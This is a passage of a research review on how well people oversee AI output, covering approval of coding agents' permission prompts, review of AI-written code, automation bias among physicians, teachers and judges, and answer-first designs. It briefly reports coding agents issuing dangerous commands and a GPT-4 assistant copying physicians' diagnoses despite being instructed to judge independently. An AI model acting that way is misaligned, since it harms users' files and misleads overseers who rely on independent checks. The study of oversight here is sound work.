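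The differences in content and in what counts as a rejection have the most direct evidence, though nobody has measured how much of the gap they explain. A higher rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers catch most problems. If half of all plans needed a change, reviewers who rejected 39% would approve at least 11 faulty plans in every 100.

Reviews can differ even when the number of rejections is the same. Felder and colleagues also gave the 16 developers an editor in which they could comment on individual parts of a plan. The developers sent plans back 21 times with the editor and 21 times without it. But with the editor they made 83 separate comments and requests, compared with 54 without it, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with six.

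### Objections to the 13.6% figure

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so losing a file wouldn't have hurt them. They knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but they may also have trusted the organisers to prevent harm. Developers at work have more to lose and know which folders matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own projects, though they may overstate how careful they are.

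Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and poor human review strengthened the case for that change. This interest is no reason to doubt the count of 143, but independent evidence is needed on the size of the problem.

These studies also found that reviewers miss problems, but their results are less extreme. Yan's participants let through about 40% of overreach when they had to approve every action, compared with the 86% of dangerous commands that the testers approved. But Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and overreach was common. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed visible failures, but they often missed defects that passed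 the automated checks, and felt highly confident when they did.

A more basic objection is that most commands are safe, so users are usually right to approve them. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the breakdowns in their sessions wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than doing irreversible damage. Users may also check the work more carefully later. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed real sessions, mostly from Claude Code, by developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of the prompts they had written, and only 59.4% of agents' code ended up in the saved project.

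These developers were not accepting everything, so a 97% approval rate for permissions doesn't mean that people accept 97% of an agent's work. But checking the result comes too late if an approved command has already deleted the only copy of a file or sent a password to a stranger.

### What happens to AI-written code

Developers often submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is added to the project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of human-written ones. They accepted 54.9% of the successful agent-assisted ones without revision. People accept AI code less readily than they approve permission prompts, but these rates don't show how carefully they read the code.

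In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for records of review on 33,596 AI-written pull requests. They found none for 61% and only AI reviews for another 23%, which leaves 16% with a recorded human review. The results differ when the comparison covers only projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests.

| In the same projects | AI-written | Human-written |
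|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People reviewed almost the same share of AI-written and human-written changes, so the lack of human review isn't specific to AI code. But about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A developer may also have read the agent's code before submitting it, so a missing review record doesn't prove that nobody checked the code.

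Other evidence suggests AI code sometimes gets more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or more mistakes to fix.

Acceptance rates are also hard to compare. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about whether projects accept AI code more or less often, depending on which agents and projects they include. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests, concludes that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance. Some rejections reflected a project's workflow rather than bad code, and people had to repair some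 of the changes that were accepted.

A study that Felder and colleagues cite followed reviewers over time and found that as they saw more pull requests from agents, they approved them more often and left fewer comments on specific lines. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would better agents, because the approval rate also rises when *e* falls. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to count the defects in the code that reviewers approved.

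## Do people override AI that is wrong, and do their overrides help?

Missed errors are easiest to count when researchers know in advance that the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) therefore used questions that Step 3.5 Flash, a language model, almost never answered correctly. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because online text rarely mentions them.

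Across five experiments, 3,132 people each received six of these questions and could decline to answer. A random subset had access to AI advice, which they had to request in the first four experiments and which appeared automatically in the fifth. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected people's pay. In the groups where it did, people earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

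| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Yet they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for those without AI. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right alone, because the share of right answers wouldn't have fallen if the AI had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

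In the unpaid groups, a wrong guess carried no penalty, so declining had no advantage. In the paid groups, answering made sense only for people who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Paying for accuracy made people ask for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the fourth experiment) and decline only slightly more often. Those with AI also got more answers right when paid for accuracy. The figures from the fifth experiment imply that paid participants with AI lost about 39 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for those without it.

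Following the AI may have been reasonable. An AI model usually knows more than someone with a vague memory of a film, and the participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked a task the AI was bad at. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people would stop declining to the same degree if the AI were usually right.

### Physicians who could see the results

In the film questions, people had little except their own memory to check the AI against. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians direct evidence that an AI was wrong. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated a made-up disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient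 and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. The physicians rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

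The physicians lost much of the evidence that could have corrected them because they followed the labels. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and in the second, about six or seven. A physician who treats nearly everyone sees many recoveries after treatment but has few untreated patients to compare them with.

Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the labels may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, and doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. A real doctor would also find it hard to justify withholding a promising drug just to test a label. These reasons explain the ratings less well, because by then the physicians had no patients left to treat and could have judged the drug by what they had seen. The experiments can't show whether it mattered that the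 labels came from an AI, because no group got the same labels from a person. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without presenting the labels as an AI's.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

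Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI instead suggested ALS, a nerve disease, and supported this with a test result that wasn't in the case.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the adjusted drop in reasoning scores for those cases was about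 28 points.

The consultations were voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians used them. Flawed advice was worse than good advice in the trial, but there was no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course.

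In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Compared with no AI, an ordinary AI model raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held in practice, an AI that gave biased predictions in fewer than about 28% of cases would help on average (4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) ≈ 0.28).

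AI that is often wrong can still help people make better judgments. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 trainee and expert eye doctors judged 120 photographs alone, then again at least a week later with an AI designed to be wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%. When the AI was wrong, they were right 47.9% of the time, close to their earlier average for all the photographs, so its errors seem to have done little harm. Having seen the photographs before may explain part of the overall improvement.

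Junior clinicians did much worse at finding false statements in medical text. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which they detected only 15.8% of the statements GPT-4o had made up, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. A false statement in fluent text may be harder to spot than a misclassified photograph, because the reader first has to suspect that something needs checking.

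### Grades with an AI's name on them

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people defer to wrong advice because it comes from an AI. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work that had wrongly been given 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that the grade came from a colleague, others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

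The researchers measured how far the teacher's grade was from the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, the average distance was 1.386 points if the grade supposedly came from a colleague and 1.586 if it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that the AI label added 0.302 points to the distance. Dividing 0.302 by 1.386 gives the study's headline figure of 22%.

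The 22% therefore measures how much further from the fair grade teachers ended up, not how many more teachers missed the error. Without the adjustment, the increase is 0.2 points, or about 14%. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off, and under either label teachers corrected about half of that error on average.

When the 5 was too lenient, teachers' grades were on average 1.942 points from the fair grade with the colleague label and 1.818 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under both labels, they were further from the fair grade than when the 5 was too harsh. This gap between lenient and harsh errors is larger than the effect of the AI label on harsh grades, so a school that wanted fairer grades would have reason to worry about generous mistakes by human graders too.

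Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Teachers rated the graders only after giving their own grade, and on average they rated the human grader as more able in both situations. Many were sceptical about AI grading in general, yet they corrected the AI's harsh grades less than a colleague's.

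### When a veto raises accuracy

The film questions and the grading task measured how people handle wrong advice. They included almost no correct advice, so they couldn't show how often the same people would have rejected it. That matters because a veto raises accuracy only if people correct more errors than they introduce.

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *k* be the share of those that the reviewer replaces with a right answer, and *s* the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong one. Then

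accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) + *ek*

Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. Review therefore helps only if

*ek* > (1 − *e*)*s*

The correction rate *k* can be lower than the detection rate, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| AI accuracy before review | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
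|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 4 | about 50 | about 94.5% |

This reviewer improves results if the AI is right less than about 89% of the time and worsens them if it is right more often. If an employer switches to a more accurate model, overrides that used to help could therefore start to do harm, even if staff review exactly as before. In practice, reviewers might be less willing to override a better model, which would lower both *k* and *s*.

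People lose some of an AI's accuracy when they work with it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians who could use a language model did worse than the model alone. Some may have rejected good advice, but others may have written poor prompts and never received it. Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment is a clearer example of harmful edits, because participants made accurate forecasts worse by adjusting them.

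Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing an error does three times as much damage as spoiling a right answer, the reviewer in the table is worth having at 90% accuracy, because the 40 corrections prevent more damage than the 45 spoiled answers cause.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers' overrides help without knowing how accurate the AI is overall. It can count how many of the overrides were right. For a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error matter equally, overrides help if more than half are correct. But the organisation can't always find out which ones were right. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.

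### Judges who overrule a risk score

The same problem arises with bail judges, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a way around it, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from factors such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention. By law, judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which together made up 18% of all recommendations.

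A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct among those released, even if the judge is bad at predicting who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80% the algorithm scored as safest.

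Some of those 80% were people the judge had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Court schedules assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone below a given risk score, the researchers could use those people's behavior to estimate how all such defendants would behave. Where no judge was quite that lenient, they extended the trend from the judges who came closest.

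On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes.

Judges might have reasonable aims that the comparison ignores, such as avoiding violent crime above all. But the results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and arrests for violent crimes, and at defendants of different races and ages. An arrest is an imperfect sign that someone committed a crime, and the comparison depends on estimates for people the judges detained. Those estimates would have to be far off to reverse such a lopsided result.

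The study's estimates for individual judges are mostly too uncertain to show reliably which judges are in the best 10%, so it would be hard to let only those judges overrule the algorithm. The study is better evidence about how common good overriding is than about which judges to trust.

### What better overriders do differently

The better judges differed from the others in how they used private information, meaning facts available to the judge that the algorithm doesn't use. Most of this information was in the same report that showed the risk score, including details of the charges and signs of mental illness. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar years of experience and political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

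In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. To justify an override, a person therefore needs both extra information and the knowledge of which parts of it matter.

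Weaker judges were also more easily swayed by dramatic events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), after weaker judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points in later work periods. The better judges didn't react this way.

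More pressure to decide correctly may change how often people follow recommendations without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before an election, but misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves from criticism, whereas Marcoccia's participants earned more only if they were right. This difference may explain why paying for accuracy worked better than public scrutiny, although answering questions about films differs from deciding bail in many other ways.

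Feedback doesn't always teach people which of their overrides are mistakes. The physicians in the drug experiments got feedback after every patient and still misjudged the treatment. They needed to see more patients for whom they had gone against the AI's label. This problem is more lasting for judges. They may learn that someone they released committed a crime, but they can't learn that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble, so their experience can make unnecessary detention look safer than it is.

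Studies disagree about whether experts are less swayed by AI. The expert eye doctors were less affected than the trainees by the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* similarly reports that physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it. But Vinas and colleagues found that physicians made the same mistakes as the public. In the grading experiment, the AI label most clearly affected teachers with advanced degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

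Results are mixed in other professions too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overruled an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another they cite, physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't fit.

Part of the conflict may arise because only some of the experts could judge cases without the AI. An eye doctor can diagnose from a photograph alone, but a physician can't use medical training to work out how an invented drug affects an invented disease. Expertise seems most likely to help when it gives the reviewer a separate way to judge the case. Even then, the benefit isn't certain. In an experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians were no more accurate overall when they recorded their own judgement of heart sounds before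 seeing the AI's.

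## Does deciding before seeing the AI's answer help?

One proposed remedy for overreliance is to make reviewers judge the case themselves before they see the AI's answer. This is common advice in medicine. The editorial *Artificial intelligence in human physiology*, for example, recommends that physicians interpret test results unaided before seeing the AI's reading.

Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which doctors used long before they had AI advice. Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the habit of ruling out an alternative diagnosis all interrupt snap judgements. The results were mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses, but training in forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors.

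Designers have adapted the idea to AI tools in several ways. For example, a doctor might check X-rays for fractures with an AI's help. In the answer-first version, the doctor studies the X-ray, records "fracture" or "no fracture", sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. With a forced delay, the AI's answer appears after a wait of perhaps 30 seconds, during which the doctor may form a view. With advice on request, the answer stays hidden until the doctor clicks a button. When a written reason is required, the doctor sees the AI's answer at once but must type why it is right before accepting it.

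Only the answer-first version makes the doctor commit to a view before seeing the AI's. With the others, a doctor can spend the delay thinking about something else, click the button immediately, or copy the AI's explanation into the box. The Greenfields analysts mostly justified their choices with the agent's arguments, so a written reason may be weak evidence that someone has thought independently.

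A stricter design never shows a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested one version, in which people judging whether a theme was present could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but had to decide for themselves.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people in the US photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

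Each participant used two randomly chosen designs. Some designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Three used cognitive forcing, which made people either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. Another version had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
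| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

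Forcing seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

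If *e* is the share of meals the AI gets wrong, forcing raises accuracy when

19*e* > 5(1 − *e*)

So *e* has to be above about 21%. The threshold is rough, because the 5-point loss is inferred from adjusted averages and could be partly due to chance. But it shows that forcing, like overriding, can make results worse once the AI is accurate enough.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored high on it, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers worry that forcing mostly helps people who already do well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites similar evidence that people high in need for cognition gain more from explanations without a recommendation.

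However, people who enjoy thinking may benefit only slightly more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 21 percentage points among those who enjoy thinking and by 17 points among the rest. The gap was clearer for the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. The gains there were 9 points and 3 points.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

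The heart-sound experiment that Bihorac describes tested whether answering first helps doctors cope with an AI that is breaking down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors.

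Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others listened, recorded a verdict and their confidence in it, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their own. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier testing. During the experiment, it classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

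Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block and better than it in the second and third, but in those two blocks they were less accurate than the answer-first group had been in its unaided first answers. Those first answers didn't become significantly less accurate as the AI failed.

In the last block, the answer-first group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible verdicts, so every mistake meant agreeing with it. The answer-first group's final answers therefore agreed with wrong advice about 48% of the time. Its first answers had been more accurate, so some people must have abandoned a correct answer they had just recorded, much as many Greenfields analysts switched after taking a side.

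Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their unaided first answers had fallen by the third block, although those answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI didn't fall significantly until the fourth. The researchers tentatively explain that the advertised 96% may have made people think a disagreement was their own mistake. They can't tell how much the mismatched pictures contributed to the results in the last block.

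The 12.5-point gap between the answer-first group (52%) and the other group (65%) has a margin of error of about 14 points, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. A test of whether the two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks was significant (p = 0.037), but over the whole experiment the groups did about equally well. The trial makes a large benefit from answering first unlikely under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence that answering first does harm.

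### What one recorded answer can do

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's can reveal a disagreement that a person might otherwise miss. For example, a doctor who classifies heart sounds correctly 75% of the time when working alone might mark a recording "normal" and then see that the AI classified it as "abnormal". The disagreement gives the doctor a reason to replay the recording and listen for a murmur.

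Suppose the second listening doesn't settle the matter. Whether the doctor should switch then depends on how accurate the AI is. Let *h* be the doctor's accuracy and *a* the AI's. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

For a doctor with an accuracy of 75%, this gives the following results.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
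|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

A doctor who believes the 96% figure has good reason to switch to the AI's answer. But the figure is out of date, and recording an answer first doesn't correct it. This could explain why people in the trial gave up right answers without being careless.

The table also shows that doctors' first answers can help detect a problem over many cases. When the AI is failing, they disagree with it more often, and a doctor can count the disagreements without knowing who was right in each one. Five disagreements in ten could still be bad luck with an accurate AI, but seven or eight would be very unlikely. A doctor who kept count, or a hospital that did so automatically, would have a warning that the AI or the doctor had a problem.

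A first answer can't make up for missing skill. If the doctor is only guessing, *h* is 50%, and they will disagree with the AI about half the time whether the AI is excellent or useless. Their first answer then doesn't help them decide whether to switch, and they can't tell from the number of disagreements whether the AI is any good.

Sticking to a first answer can also do harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* warns that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. If the AI really is 96% accurate, the doctor in the example would be wrong in 89% of the disagreements where they kept their own answer.

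### When the AI is usually right

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for discussing diagnoses. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first worked out their answers with conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and reconsidered them.

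The second group scored 75% on average before consulting the AI and 82% after. Physicians who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which wasn't significantly higher. But they did 8.9 points better than the second group on the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps. In the second group, consulting the AI raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A design that made physicians more reluctant to change their minds could therefore have made them less accurate.

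The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. Yet in a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A physician could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A tool that asks for the person's answer first should therefore withhold it from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

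### Why the results differ

Other recent tests don't give a consistent picture either. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about the AI's plan instead of asking people to give their own answer first. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before deciding whether to accept the work, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group had no questions.

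Participants accepted faulty work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the what-if questions. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were linked to less accurate feedback than having no questions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that either kind of question is better than none.

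The results may differ partly because some AI answers were easier to check than others. In the meal experiment, the ingredient the AI had overlooked was visible in the photograph, and people without AI found it about half the time. Someone who hears a heart sound again still has to interpret the same ambiguous noise. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* used two tasks with checkable answers, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Its forcing method was to show only part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. When an explanation makes an answer easy to check, withholding part of it may just make checking harder.

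People's beliefs about the AI may matter as much. Schlicker's participants had read a high accuracy figure and got no feedback that could correct it. Everett's physicians were told that the AI could make mistakes, though it was usually right. Making people decide first probably helps most when they can check the AI's answer and have some reason to doubt it, but none of these experiments varied both conditions to test this.

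Expertise gives only some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public saw labels from an AI on an educational task. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. In the heart-sound trial, adjusting for participants' experience and self-rated skill didn't change the conclusions.

The experiments leave the role of incentives unclear. Buçinca and colleagues offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch of participants. Ghosh and colleagues paid by the hour, Everett and colleagues paid for completing the session, and Schlicker's participants were volunteers. Paying for accuracy helped people resist bad advice to some extent in the film-question experiments, which did vary it. A doctor with a real patient has a much stronger motive to be accurate than a small bonus provides, but often has less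 time.

### Time and patience

Answering first can take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who had the AI from the start, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At that rate, 20 cases would take about half an hour longer.

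The extra time is harder to justify when decisions are frequent and trivial. A 30-second wait before each of 50 permission prompts would add 25 minutes to a coding session. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may simply rely on the AI's output when a task demands more attention than they have. Time spent on a forced step could therefore lead to less careful checking elsewhere. But Schlicker and colleagues note that regular practice at judging cases unaided may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, a benefit that a short experiment can't measure.

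Users may also dislike being made to think. In the meal experiment, they rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion at once (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average they also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The trade-off was clearer when the AI was wrong, because people then tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less. People who enjoy effortful thinking reduced their overreliance the most, yet they rated the forcing designs significantly lower for liking and trust. Lower trust may have been appropriate, since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

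A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people in medicine and law to tolerate such steps more readily than users of consumer products, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. The physicians in Everett's study fit this view. In the answer-first group, 98% enjoyed working with the tool and 95% said they would use it in their daily work, almost the same as in the other group. But physicians who volunteer for a study of AI diagnosis are probably keener on such tools than their colleagues.

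User ratings are a poor guide to which forcing step works. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants found the what-if questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, but they accepted more faulty work after answering the what-if questions.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing steps only for the small share of decisions where they are likely to improve the result. This would spare users most of the delay and irritation. But the tool would have to predict which AI answers are unreliable, and a failing AI may give wrong answers with no sign that they are unreliable.

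## How can review be arranged so that people really judge?

Even when people answer first, whether they really judge an output depends on what the screen shows them, how many outputs they must review, and whether they have the time, skill and authority to object.

### When an explanation replaces checking

Many AI tools give a written reason for each recommendation, in the hope that reviewers will notice when the reason is bad. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 contest submissions should advance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners. Some evaluators worked without AI. Others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or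 reject each submission, either alone or with a written explanation.

The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. According to an abstract of the 2026 version on the TECHNIS seminar series website, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not, even though evaluators followed them more. The explanations made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they rejected more submissions that the panel would have advanced. The 2025 version reported that both groups with AI did better than people without it. In both versions, adding explanations did not improve decisions, but it is less clear whether explanations cancelled the whole benefit of the recommendations.

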